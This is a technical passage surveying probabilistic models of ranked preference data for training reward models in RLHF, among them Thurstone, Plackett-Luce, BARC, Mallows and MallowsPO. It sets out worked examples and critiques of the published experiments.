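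Virtual comparisons keep rewards finite. Under plain Bradley-Terry, a response that has won all five of its comparisons against an opponent with reward 0 has an infinite reward, because a higher value always fits slightly better. Chen and colleagues add an imaginary item that beats every real item once and loses to it once, as judged by an imaginary perfect annotator. Bugakova and colleagues do the same. If the imaginary item also has reward 0 and these comparisons carry full weight, the response now has six wins and one loss, and its reward is $\log 6$, or 1.79. The imaginary item also connects groups that nobody has compared with each other, but only by assuming that their rewards centre on the same point. Because each imaginary win comes with an imaginary loss, virtual comparisons don't help determine whether the ranking or its reverse is correct.

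## Modelling whole rankings with latent scores

When an annotator ranks nine responses, a pairwise reliability model treats the ranking as 36 independent labels, even though pairs from the same ranking depend on each other. Models in the Thurstone family describe the whole ranking at once. They assume that the annotator forms a noisy impression of each response and reports the order of those impressions.

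### A noisy score for every item

Annotator $j$ gives item $i$ the score

$$Z_{ij} = r_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward that all annotators share and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise, and then lists the items from the highest score to the lowest. The analyst sees only the order. Leaving an item out doesn't change the scores of the others, so with independent noise every model of this kind has the internal consistency described earlier for Plackett-Luce.

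Normal noise gives the Thurstone-Mosteller-Daniels model. Noise from the Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail, gives the Plackett-Luce model. The difference between two Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, so for two items the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Bradley-Terry noise and normal noise of the same variance are hard to tell apart on close comparisons, but they predict different error rates at large reward gaps. At a gap of 6, an annotator picks the worse response about once in 400 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 2,100 under normal noise. A wrong label at that gap therefore produces a gradient on the rewards about twice as large under normal noise. That gradient keeps growing with the gap, whereas under Bradley-Terry it never exceeds 1. An analyst who chooses normal noise thus has more reason to model careless annotators.

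The noise distribution also affects where in a ranking mistakes occur. For items with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, Plackett-Luce swaps the top two with probability 0.216 and the bottom two with probability 0.179. Normal noise is symmetric, so it makes these two mistakes equally likely.

Neither version solves the "cat" and "feline" problem, because that requires similar responses to share noise. Normal models can represent shared noise with correlations, but the correlations add parameters.

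Plackett-Luce is much easier to compute. The largest of several independent Gumbel scores again has a Gumbel distribution, and its value reveals nothing about which item produced it. Once the winner is out, the contest among the remaining items starts afresh, and the probability of the ranking is a simple product. The maximum of several normal scores is not normal, so this shortcut fails. The probability of a ranking of $N$ items is then an integral of the joint normal density over every set of scores that has the right order:

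$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ N) = \int_{z_1 > z_2 > \dots > z_N} \prod_{i=1}^{N} \phi(z_i - r_i)\, dz_1 \cdots dz_N,$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. For two items only the difference between the scores matters, and that difference is normal, so a standard function gives the answer. For 24 items the integral has 23 dimensions after subtracting a common shift, and no formula for it exists. Simulating rankings and counting matches is hopeless too, because 24 items have about $6 \times 10^{23}$ possible orders. Analysts usually avoid the integral by treating the scores themselves as unknowns and sampling them along with the rewards.

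### Two annotators with unequal noise

Suppose a careful annotator, whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, ranks three responses in the order A, B, C. A careless annotator, whose noise has a standard deviation of 1.41, ranks them C, B, A. Under the prior, the three rewards are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst knows both noise levels.

If the two annotators were equally noisy, their rankings would cancel and all three rewards would tie. With unequal noise, the most probable rewards follow the careful annotator's order, at about 0.25 for A, 0 for B and -0.25 for C. The careful ranking alone gives a probability of about 0.90 that A is better than C, and adding the careless ranking lowers it to about 0.72.

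Two careless annotators who both report C, B, A exactly balance the careful one, so the most probable rewards are equal. Adding a third puts the most probable rewards in the order C, B, A. Two are enough because a ranking gives the order of the scores but not the distances between them, and near a tie its effect on the estimated rewards is proportional to one over the standard deviation of the annotator's noise. If the annotators had reported their scores, each would be weighted in proportion to one over the variance of their noise, and it would take four careless annotators to balance the careful one.

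In practice the analyst has to estimate the noise levels too. These two rankings alone can't show which annotator is more careful, so a prior that treats both annotators alike would leave A and C tied. Breaking the tie requires rankings from other annotators.

### BARC: rewards from features, weights for annotators

Li, Yi and Liu (2016), in *Bayesian Analysis of Rank Data with Covariates and Heterogeneous Rankers*, build on the normal version. Their model, BARC, splits each reward into a part that measured features explain and a part that they don't:

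$$r_i = \alpha_i + x_i^\top \beta.$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature vector of item $i$, $\beta$ is the vector of feature weights, and $\alpha_i$ is the part of the item's reward that its features don't explain. Both $\alpha_i$ and $\beta$ have normal priors centred on 0. Items with similar features get similar rewards unless the rankings give evidence that they differ. Without $\alpha_i$ the model would be a plain regression, and two items with identical features would always get the same reward.

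The labels are not enough to separate the two parts completely, because changes in the $\alpha_i$ can offset a change in $\beta$. The prior therefore helps determine how much the features explain. Li and colleagues recommend a typical size of about 1 for the leftover parts and 10 for the feature weights, which favours explaining rewards through features where the data allow it.

A reward model for language models has nearly the same structure. A neural network replaces $x_i^\top\beta$, and there is no $\alpha_i$, since the network must also score responses that nobody has ranked. BARC would estimate $\alpha_i$ as 0 for such a response, so it would also predict from features alone.

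The extension for unequal annotators, BARCW, gives annotator $j$ a weight $w_j$ and sets the variance of their noise to $1/w_j$. For two items this becomes

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{w_j/2}\;(r_A - r_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the scaling model for pairs with a normal curve in place of the logistic one and with $\sqrt{w_j}$ in the role of $\beta_j$.

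The prior allows only three weights, each with probability one third: 2 for reliable annotators, 1 for mediocre ones and 0.5 for poor ones. At a reward gap of 1, these annotators order a pair correctly with probability 0.84, 0.76 and 0.69 respectively. Li and colleagues chose so few weights to keep their sampler from getting stuck, and they expect to lose little precision. Even the lowest weight describes someone who does much better than chance, so BARCW cannot represent an annotator who clicks at random or ranks in reverse. It can only reduce that person's influence.

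Fitting the model produces many draws from the posterior, each a complete set of plausible rewards. Sorting the items by their average reward over the draws gives the aggregate ranking. To measure the uncertainty in an item's position, the analyst ranks the items within every draw. If an item lies between 9th and 15th place in the middle 95% of the draws, that range is its 95% credible interval. Because each interval describes only one item, two items with overlapping intervals may still have a clear order, which the analyst can check by counting the draws in which one ranks above the other.

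### What the features and the weights contribute

Li and colleagues tested BARC on simulated rankings of 50 items by 10 annotators, and measured error as the share of item pairs that the aggregate ranking puts in the wrong order. A linear function of four features explained the true rewards fully in one scenario, partly in another, and hardly at all in the last. The baseline was the Borda count, which averages each item's positions across the rankings.

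At a middling noise level, the Borda count got 21.6% of pairs wrong in the linear scenario, and BARC got 15.2% wrong. When the features were useless, BARC did no better than Borda (27.3% against 27.0%). Without features, the normal model stayed within about 1.5% of Borda's error in every setting. So when all annotators are equally reliable and each ranks every item, latent scores by themselves add almost nothing to the accuracy of a simple average. They are useful because an analyst can add features, annotator weights and intervals to them.

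The gain from the features also depends on the prior. Varying the typical size of the feature weights $\beta$ between 1 and 10 made almost no difference, but when Li and colleagues raised the typical size of the leftover parts $\alpha_i$ from 1 to 10, most of the gain disappeared, because large $\alpha_i$ can account for what $\beta$ could have explained.

Another simulation had 80 items and two kinds of annotator. Five of the ten had noise with a standard deviation of 5 and the other five had 40. The table gives the percentage of pairs in the wrong order:

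| Role of the features | Borda | Plackett-Luce | BARC | BARCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the rewards fully | 21.4 | 22.3 | 14.5 | 12.4 |
| Explain them partly | 20.0 | 21.0 | 15.1 | 13.0 |
| Explain almost nothing | 27.5 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 25.9 |

Weighting the annotators cut the error by about 14% where features helped and by about 6% where they didn't. These gains are modest given how much the annotators differed in quality. The prior may be part of the reason, since the weights can differ only by a factor of 4, while the true variances differed by a factor of 64. Still, the estimated weights separated the two groups well.

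These results are little evidence about whether normal noise is better than Gumbel noise. Li and colleagues generated the data with normal noise, which favours their own model, and gave the Plackett-Luce model neither features nor weights. Even with the least noise in the linear scenario, Plackett-Luce got 12.5% of pairs wrong, compared with 2.6% for Borda. The cause may be numerical, because rewards without a prior can diverge when annotators almost all agree.

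### Quarterbacks and orthodontic cases

The first real dataset contains 13 experts' rankings of 24 American football quarterbacks in week 12 of the 2014 season, along with the players' statistics. The choice of method barely changed the final order. BARC, BARCW and the Borda count agreed on the top fifteen players and the bottom four, and weighting the experts moved only four players, all between 16th and 20th place. The credible intervals were wide in the middle of the list, where the experts and the methods disagreed. A few elite players ranked clearly above the rest. Touchdown rate (positive) and interception rate (negative) had the clearest effects.

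The weights were more informative than the ranking. BARCW gave six experts clearly higher weights than the rest, one a middling weight, and the remaining six weights close to 0.5, the lowest value the prior allows. Li and colleagues then checked the weights against outside data, which few tests of reliability models do. They compared the weights with the experts' prediction accuracy at the end of the season, which had not been used to fit the model, and found a correlation of 0.784. With 13 experts the plausible range is wide, roughly 0.41 to 0.93, but even the lower end suggests that the weights measured some skill.

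The other dataset comes from Peking University, where 69 orthodontists judged the results of 108 treatments. To make the task manageable, the organisers split the cases into nine groups of 12. Each orthodontist ranked the cases within every group but not across groups, so the rankings cover only 594 of the 5,778 possible pairs. The features are eleven measurements of the teeth.

Preference data for language models have the same structure, with a separate group of responses for each prompt. Shared features connect the groups. If orthodontists consistently rank cases with a large overjet (protruding upper front teeth) near the bottom of their group, the model learns a weight for overjet and can use it to compare cases across groups. A reward model likewise learns from many prompts which text properties annotators prefer, and applies this to prompts it has not seen.

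A simulation by Li and colleagues shows how much such a connection helps. They divided 80 items at random into groups and revealed only the order within each group. With sixteen groups of five, this left only 5% of all pairs. Going from one group to sixteen raised the error from 12.0% of pairs to 20.3% without features, and from 10.1% to 11.7% with them. The random division helped the version without features because it made the groups about equally good on average. This may not hold when each group contains the responses to one prompt, because language models answer some prompts well and others badly.

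All versions of the model put the same three orthodontic cases at the top and the same three at the bottom, though not always in the same order. The credible intervals were again wide for cases in the middle of the ranking. Measures of overall displacement, such as overjet, counted more against a case than local displacements did. There is no outside standard for checking the aggregate ranking, and the weights are harder to interpret here. A version of BARC that sorts annotators into opinion groups found two groups, of 45 and 24 orthodontists, and BARCW gave most of the smaller group low or middling weights.

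The orthodontic data is only partly comparable to preference data. Every orthodontic case received 69 judgements, whereas many prompts receive only one. Researchers also chose the eleven measurements because they knew they were relevant, while a reward model has to learn its features from the same noisy labels.

### Unreliable rankings under Plackett-Luce

Gumbel noise keeps the simple product formula, and there are several ways to add reliability to it. An analyst can multiply the rewards in the formula by a factor for each annotator, which has the same effect as changing the size of the noise. Johnson (2019), in *Bayesian Modelling and Analysis of Ranked Data*, takes a different route with the weighted Plackett-Luce model. A ranking is either informative, in which case it follows Plackett-Luce, or uninformative, in which case every order is equally likely. With a prior probability $p$ that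 it is informative, the posterior probability is

$$\frac{p\,P_{\mathrm{PL}}}{p\,P_{\mathrm{PL}} + (1-p)/K!},$$

where $P_{\mathrm{PL}}$ is the Plackett-Luce probability of the ranking and $K$ the number of items.

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and $p = 0.5$, an annotator who returns the correct order A, B, C is informative with probability 0.74, and one who returns the reverse order with probability 0.13. If $p$ is 0.8, these figures rise to 0.92 and 0.37. The result therefore depends heavily on the prior for a single ranking of three items, and less so for longer rankings. The prior can also differ between annotators. For a set of basketball rankings, Johnson compared a "staggered" choice of $p$ with 0.5 for everyone, and reported the results by the annotators' self-assigned groups.

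This is the guessing model of the previous section applied to whole rankings, and it protects the rewards in the same way. Its drawback is that it allows only two kinds of ranking, informative rankings and guesses. A probability of 0.5 means the analyst doesn't know whether the ranking was informative, not that the annotator has middling skill. An annotator who reliably identifies the best response but orders the others carelessly produces rankings that fit neither kind.

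Another Bayesian approach is Deng and co-authors' *Bayesian aggregation of order-based rank data* (2014), which, as Li and colleagues note, can distinguish high-quality annotators from low-quality ones. Johnson compares it with his own method on the basketball data, where it gives the probability that each team is "relevant", meaning one of the good teams. These probabilities are enough to draw up a shortlist, but training a reward model requires a measure of how much better one response is than another.

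*DATELINE* (Han, 2018) comes closest to the RLHF setting. A neural network computes each item's reward from its features, and each annotator has probabilities $\eta^1, \eta^2, \dots$ that the true best item appears first, second, and so on in their reported ranking. An expert has nearly all the probability on first place, while an amateur has a good deal on second. For two items, the formula reduces to Crowd-BT's reversal model.

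For longer rankings, the probabilities given by DATELINE's formula do not always sum to 1. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and $\eta = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, the probabilities of the six possible orders add up to 1.02. The total changes with the rewards, so a fit that maximises this formula may shift the rewards slightly in ways the data don't justify. Han proves bounds on the estimation error, assuming the annotators' probabilities have already been estimated correctly. The design is relevant to reward models, but Han reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

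All these versions assume that annotators choose the best item first and work down, but some people discard the worst responses first. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, an annotator who works from the bottom up swaps the bottom two with probability 0.216 and the top two with probability 0.179. Under standard Plackett-Luce, swapping the top two is more likely. The extended Plackett-Luce model treats the order in which people fill the places as another unknown. This takes a lot of computation, since a ranking of nine items has 362,880 possible filling orders. Johnson found that ordinary sampling explored these orders poorly and used several linked samplers instead. Assuming that annotators fill only the highest or lowest open place reduces the number of orders to 256. If the developer controls the interface, it is even simpler to record the order of the clicks.

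Li and colleagues describe a related variant by Benter that lets choices become more random further down the list. It suits rankings from annotators who care about the winner and hurry through the rest.

### Letting items tie

In all the models so far, two rewards are never exactly equal, so the aggregate ranking puts every item in its own place even when the data can't separate them. Li and colleagues suggest that a list with ties might be more appropriate for the quarterbacks than a full order. When an annotator reports a tie, BARC treats the pair as if the annotator had not compared the two items, although a tie is evidence that their rewards are close.

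Rank-clustered models give ties a positive probability. The prior first sorts the items into clusters at random and then draws one reward for each cluster, so items in the same cluster have exactly the same reward. The data determine the number of clusters and their members. Suppose the prior gives two responses a 50% chance of being tied and otherwise treats every preference probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If 11 of 20 annotators prefer A, the probability of a tie rises to 77%. If 15 of 20 prefer A, it falls to 24%.

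The computation grows quickly with the number of items, because nine items can be clustered in 21,147 ways and 24 items in more than $10^{17}$. Johnson's most general model clusters the items separately within each group of like-minded annotators. The benefit for training a reward model is probably small, because a tie and a gap of 0.05 have almost the same effect on the loss. Ties are more useful for decisions about the data, such as which pairs to send to more annotators. They apply only to items in the dataset, since a new response belongs to no cluster until someone has ranked it.

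### How many rankings it takes

*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) shows how the amount of data needed depends on the noise. It studies latent-score models in which the logarithm of the noise density is concave, which covers normal, Gumbel, logistic, Laplace and uniform noise. Its algorithms require only an upper limit $V$ on the noise variance, not the type of noise. The goal is a ranking that misorders two items only if their rewards differ by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

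When annotators rank all the items, the required number of rankings grows in proportion to $V/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in the worst case. Halving the tolerance therefore takes four times as much data. The algorithm counts how often each item beats each other item. It relies on a guarantee that, for any noise of this kind, an item ahead by at least $\varepsilon$ wins with probability at least

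$$\frac12 + \frac12 \min\left\{\frac23, \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{6V}}\right\}.$$

For $V = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ this is 0.60. The true figure for normal noise with that variance is 0.64, so not knowing the shape of the noise makes fairly little difference.

When annotators name only their favourite, the requirement becomes $V/(P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2)$, where $P_{\min}$ is the probability that the least popular item wins. If two poor responses almost never win, the data contain little information about which is better. Under Plackett-Luce with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the worst item wins 9% of the time. With nine items spaced one unit apart, it wins about once in 4,700 choices. Earlier work reported a much lower requirement for favourites, but Alovisetti and colleagues point out that it measured errors on the exponential scale, where mistakes among poor items hardly count. That is acceptable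 for a developer who only wants to find the best response, but a reward model trained on favourites alone will learn little about how poor responses differ in quality.

The guarantees also require many rankings. For nine items, two of them almost equal, with $V = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a 5% chance of failure, the algorithm's stopping rule requires about 7,500 complete rankings of the same items. No prompt in a preference dataset has close to that many, so ranking its responses this precisely requires using information from other prompts through shared features. The theory also assumes that all annotators have the same noise distribution, so it does not establish how much data an analyst needs to learn the rewards and the annotators' reliability together.

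## Modelling whole rankings by distance from a consensus order

Thurstone and Plackett-Luce models give each response a reward and derive the probability of a ranking from the rewards. The Mallows model, which Colin Mallows published in 1957, uses a single consensus order of the responses instead of rewards. It assumes that annotators report noisy versions of this order, with large departures less likely than small ones.

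### Counting swaps

The probability of a ranking $\mu$ is

$$P(\mu) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(\mu,\mu_0)}}{Z(\phi)}, \qquad Z(\phi) = \sum_{\mu'} \phi^{\,d(\mu',\mu_0)},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the consensus order, $d$ a distance between rankings and $\phi$ the dispersion parameter. With $\phi$ near 0, almost everyone reports the consensus order. With $\phi = 1$, all orders are equally likely. The normalising constant $Z(\phi)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

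Three distances are common. The Kendall distance counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite order, and Kendall's tau is the same count rescaled to run from 1 to -1. The footrule distance adds up how many places each item moves between the two rankings. The Spearman distance adds up the squares of those moves.

Suppose the consensus order is A, B, C and $\phi = 0.5$, so that under the Kendall distance each swapped pair halves the probability. The consensus order has weight 1. Two rankings have one swap and weight 0.5 each, two have two swaps and weight 0.25 each, and the reversed order has weight 0.125. The sum is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 2.625, so an annotator reports the consensus order with probability 1/2.625 = 0.38. The other two distances give different probabilities at the same $\phi$:

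| Ranking | Kendall | Footrule | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.593 | 0.651 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| B, A, C | 0.190 | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| B, C, A | 0.095 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.037 | 0.003 |

The Kendall version describes an annotator who compares every pair independently, gets each comparison right with probability $1/(1+\phi)$, here 2/3, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. Gupta and Narayanan start from a flipping model, which this process extends to whole rankings.

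The choice of distance can change the consensus order, which is the order with the smallest total distance to the reported rankings. In the earlier example, three of the five annotators rank B, R, G and two rank R, G, B. Under the Kendall distance, the total is 4 for B, R, G and 5 for R, B, G, so B, the majority's favourite, comes first. Under the Spearman distance, the totals are 12 and 10, so R comes first. Minimising the Spearman distance always sorts items by their average place, as the Borda count does.

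### Order without magnitude

In the Kendall example, an annotator ranks A above B with probability 0.67 and B above C with the same probability, whatever the three items are. If 95% of annotators put B above C but only 55% put A above B, no value of $\phi$ fits both figures. Bradley-Terry fits them with score gaps of 2.94 and 0.20, respectively.

Ignoring magnitudes helps when annotators label carelessly. Under Bradley-Terry, a label that contradicts a reward gap of 6 adds 6 more to the loss than a label that agrees with it. Under the Kendall model with $\phi = 0.5$, swapping two neighbours in the consensus order always adds 0.69 to the loss, however much better one of them is. The model also has no latent scores, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between normal and Gumbel noise.

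A consensus order does not show how much better one answer is than another. This is a serious limitation for a reward model, because the last step of RLHF balances reward against drift from the reference model. If places in the order were used as rewards, an excellent answer, a nearly identical one and a dangerous one ranked consecutively would each be one unit from the next. The certainty of the order does not measure the size of these differences, because with enough rankings even a trivial difference becomes certain.

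The Kendall model also lacks the internal consistency of Plackett-Luce. In a ranking of three, A beats C with probability 0.76, but if B is missing, A and C are neighbours in the consensus order and the same $\phi$ gives 0.67. This is awkward for language models, because the responses to a prompt are an arbitrary sample of what the model could have written.

### The normalising constant

The sum $Z(\phi)$ has one term for every possible ranking, or 362,880 terms for nine items. It is the same for every consensus order, because relabelling the items doesn't change the distances. An analyst who knows $\phi$ can therefore ignore $Z(\phi)$ when estimating the consensus order, but estimating $\phi$ requires computing $Z(\phi)$ at many values of $\phi$.

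For the Kendall distance there is a shortcut. Build a ranking by inserting the items one at a time in consensus order. The $i$-th item can go at the bottom of the list, which creates no swaps, or up to $i-1$ places higher, which creates one swap per place. Therefore

$$Z(\phi) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{\,i-1}\right).$$

For three items and $\phi = 0.5$ this is 1 × 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, as before.

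The footrule and Spearman distances have no such formula, and computing their constants exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the list grows. Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, make the sum manageable by grouping rankings by distance. With nine items the footrule takes only 21 different values, so the sum has 21 terms once the rankings at each distance have been counted. Published counts cover up to 50 items for the footrule and 14 for Spearman. For longer lists, Vitelli and colleagues estimate $Z$ by random sampling, once, before fitting the model. Preference data with four to nine responses per prompt is well within both limits, so computing the constant is no obstacle.

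### A posterior over orders

Finding the single best order is also NP-hard in general, and that order alone doesn't show how close the alternatives were. Vitelli and colleagues instead compute a joint posterior over the consensus order and the dispersion. They give every order the same prior probability and use a prior on the dispersion that is nearly flat where the data matter. The exact setting of the dispersion prior barely affected the consensus order in their simulations. An analyst with a prior opinion about the order can enter it as the ranking of one extra, imaginary annotator.

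For example, suppose two annotators rank A, B, C, a third ranks B, A, C, and $\phi$ is known to be 0.5 under the Kendall distance. The order A, B, C has a total distance of 1 to the three rankings, B, A, C has 2, and the other four orders have between 4 and 8. Each unit of distance halves an order's weight, so after rescaling, A, B, C has a posterior probability of 0.58 and B, A, C has 0.29. Adding the probabilities of the orders that start with A gives a 66% probability that A is best, and adding those that end with C gives an 88% probability that C is worst. Longer lists have too many orders to enumerate, so Vitelli and colleagues draw orders from the posterior with a Metropolis-Hastings sampler and count how often an item is, for example, among the top five.

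The method also accepts partial data, such as a top three or a handful of pairwise comparisons. It fills in each annotator's missing ranks at random, consistent with what the annotator reported, and alternates between updating the consensus order and updating the completed rankings. Items that nobody has ranked don't affect the most probable consensus order, so the analyst can drop them. Like rank clustering, the method can't rank new responses.

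### Learning the distance from the data

The analyst usually chooses the distance. Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, estimate it along with the consensus order and the dispersion. Their distance raises the number of places each item moves to a power and adds up the results, so an exponent of 1 gives the footrule and 2 gives Spearman. A high exponent makes one long move much less likely than several short ones. The method first finds the order with the smallest total footrule distance to the observed rankings, a matching problem that computers solve quickly. They prove that this order converges to the true one whatever the true exponent, if the rankings come from a model of this kind. The method then chooses the exponent and dispersion that fit best around that order.

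They tested the model on experts' rankings of ten college teams and on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The table gives the percentage of pairs in unseen rankings that each fitted model ordered correctly:

| Data | Learned exponent | Learned distance | Kendall | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 1.10 | 59.9 | 56.4 | 49.5 |
| Football | 0.44 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 53.3 |
| Sushi | 0.76 | 51.6 | 51.1 | 48.2 |

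The learned distance clearly helps only on the basketball data, and on the other two datasets no model does much better than chance. The Plackett-Luce results look unreliable. Alimohammadi and Asgari suggest that overfitting caused its poor basketball score, but a model with nine free parameters can hardly overfit 700 rankings. It also scored below chance on sushi, even though the test rankings were a random sample of the same data, which suggests a problem in the fitting or the scoring.

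The computational guarantees apply only to exponents of at least 1, and two of the three estimates are lower. With 100 teams the estimated exponent was almost 0, and at 0 the distance only counts how many items have moved. For exponents of at least 1, the method approximates $Z$ by ruling out moves of more than a few places. With ten items, the approximation took 0.06 seconds and was off by 0.03%. That test assumed much less dispersion than the fitted models showed. Lower dispersion makes long moves rarer and the approximation easier.

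### Dispersion as a measure of reliability

All these versions use one dispersion for everyone. Giving each annotator $j$ their own $\phi_j$ would turn it into a reliability parameter, with 0 for someone who always reports the consensus order and 1 for someone who ranks at random. The best-fitting consensus order would then minimise a weighted total,

$$\sum_j (-\log \phi_j)\, d(\mu_j, \mu_0).$$

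An annotator with $\phi = 0.5$ has a weight of 0.69 and one with $\phi = 0.8$ has a weight of 0.22, so it takes four annotators with $\phi = 0.8$ to outvote one with $\phi = 0.5$. Values above 1 would describe people who rank in reverse. The standard model excludes these values, but they are easy to add under the Kendall distance, because $\phi = 2$ gives the same distribution as $\phi = 0.5$ centred on the reversed consensus order.

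An analyst can learn far more about an annotator from a long ranking than from a short one. With three items and a known consensus order, an annotator with $\phi = 0.5$ reports that order 2.3 times as often as someone who ranks at random. With nine items, the ratio is about 2,400. When annotators each rank only a few short lists, an analyst can estimate one dispersion per group instead of one per annotator, for example one for specialists and one for online workers. Vitelli and colleagues also sort annotators into groups, but give each group its own consensus order, which allows for differences in taste as well as in care.

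### One dispersion per prompt: MallowsPO

Two projects have used Mallows models to train language models, and both attach the dispersion to the prompt. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the fact that the penalised RLHF objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

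Solving this for the reward gives $\tau \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt. That term cancels in the reward gap $\Delta$ between the preferred and the rejected response. DPO therefore computes $\Delta$ from the language model's own probabilities and minimises the Bradley-Terry loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, object that people agree about some prompts more than others. Nearly everyone accepts 2 as the answer to 1 + 1, but not New York as the best American city to live in. They assume that each prompt $x$ has its own consensus order of responses and its own dispersion $\phi(x)$, and define a response's reward as minus its place in that order. The order itself never has to be found, because the language model's probabilities supply the rewards, as in DPO. With the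 Spearman distance the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(c(x)\,\Delta\big), \qquad c(x) = -2\log\phi(x).$$

At $\phi = 0.61$ the multiplier $c$ is 1 and the loss is the same as DPO's. The loss has the same form as the scaling model for pairs, $\sigma(\beta_s\Delta)$, but the multiplier is attached to the prompt instead of the annotator. The loss no longer uses order alone, since $\Delta$ can take any value, not just a whole number of places.

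A prompt with little dispersion has a large multiplier $c$, which makes its first updates stronger but also makes training converge to a smaller gap $\Delta$. For example, if 90% of annotators prefer one response, the loss is lowest at $c\Delta = 2.2$, so doubling $c$ halves the gap. Chen and colleagues prove the equivalent result that a larger $c$ acts like a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model on that prompt.

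A second version uses the Kendall distance and replaces the logistic curve with one that gives 0.67 at a gap of 1 and 0.76 at a gap of 2 when $\phi = 0.5$. This curve jumps at a gap of 0, so training uses a smooth approximation. One of the two proposed approximations is logistic, which makes the Kendall version the same as the Spearman version except for the penalty strength.

Chen and colleagues estimate $\phi(x)$ from the language model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about each next word, averaged over the two responses, rather than from disagreement in the annotators' labels. They treat high entropy as high dispersion and rescale the multipliers to average 1 over the dataset. Almost all the multipliers lie between 0.8 and 1.2 on film reviews, but they vary more on the human-labelled dialogues in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. The estimated dispersion is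 high for prompts about overcoming a fear or fun things to do in the ocean, and low for a question about which city the Summer Palace is in.

These examples are plausible, but entropy measures how many ways the model could word an answer. People may explain photosynthesis in many different ways and still agree on which explanation is wrong. The only check against a known dispersion uses artificial data drawn from a Mallows model, so it doesn't test whether the estimate predicts human disagreement.

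Even a perfect estimate of $\phi(x)$ would not measure how reliable any annotator is. MallowsPO changes only how much each prompt counts relative to others, so if a careful and a careless annotator label the same prompt, both labels get the same weight. Dispersion and unreliability can also be hard to tell apart in the data, since annotators may disagree often on a prompt because their tastes differ or because some of them are careless.

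The measured gains are mostly small. Chen and colleagues trained the small language model Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic dialogues with two versions of MallowsPO, then had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of a DPO-trained copy. The MallowsPO models won 51% to 58% of comparisons on similar prompts and 53% to 61% on two other datasets. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they used AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Adding the multiplier raised the win rate, corrected for answer length, from 42.6% to 43.1% for DPO and from 50.0% to 51.9% for SimPO, a variant of DPO, with standard deviations of about 0.8 points. In one comparison, MallowsPO beat DPO in five of six training settings.

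A reward model produced the preference labels for the Llama experiment. It gives the same answer every time, so there was no disagreement between annotators to adjust for. Chen and colleagues leave open why their method beats DPO and how the dispersion contributes. Shuffling the multipliers among the prompts would test whether the improvement depends on matching each multiplier to its own prompt.

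### Ranked choices with the Mallows-RMJ model

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, train on choices from larger sets, where the annotator names the best response or the best few in order. Under most Mallows models, the probability of such a choice is a sum over all the full rankings that agree with it. Tang and Feng avoid the sum with a distance called the reverse major index (RMJ). It goes down the reported ranking of $n$ items and adds $n-i$ whenever the items in places $i$ and $i+1$ are in the wrong order. The probability of choosing the $k$-th best of $m$ responses is then simply

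$$\frac{\phi^{\,k-1}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{\,m-1}}.$$

With $\phi = 0.5$ and five responses, the best one wins 52% of the time and the others win 26%, 13%, 6% and 3%. With two responses, the better one wins with probability 0.67, no matter how much better it is or which other responses exist. The RMJ model therefore avoids the inconsistency of the Kendall version.

The convenient formula can make a large error more likely than a small one. If the consensus order is A, B, C, the ranking B, C, A has a distance of 1 and B, A, C has a distance of 2. With $\phi = 0.5$, an annotator is therefore twice as likely to give B, C, A, which puts the best response last, as B, A, C, which only swaps the top two. This seems implausible for human annotators.

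For a single favourite, the loss is $-\log\phi(x)$ times the number of rejected responses that currently have a higher reward than the chosen one. Small changes to the language model usually leave that number unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. Tang and Feng replace the count with a smooth version, where each rejected response contributes $-\log\phi(x)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$. They estimate $\phi(x)$ from the language model's entropy, as MallowsPO does.

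The smooth loss is bounded, and labels that contradict a large gap hardly affect it. At a gap of 6, a contradicting label's gradient is about 1/400 of what it would be under DPO, if $-\log\phi(x)$ is 1. As with the guessing model for pairs, this limits the damage from careless labels but makes mistaken rewards harder to correct. Smoothing makes the loss depend on the gap again, but the gap doesn't measure strength of preference. If 51% of labels favour A over B, the average loss is proportional to $0.51 - 0.02\,\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in A's favour, so it keeps falling as the gap grows, whereas Bradley-Terry would settle at a gap of 0.04.

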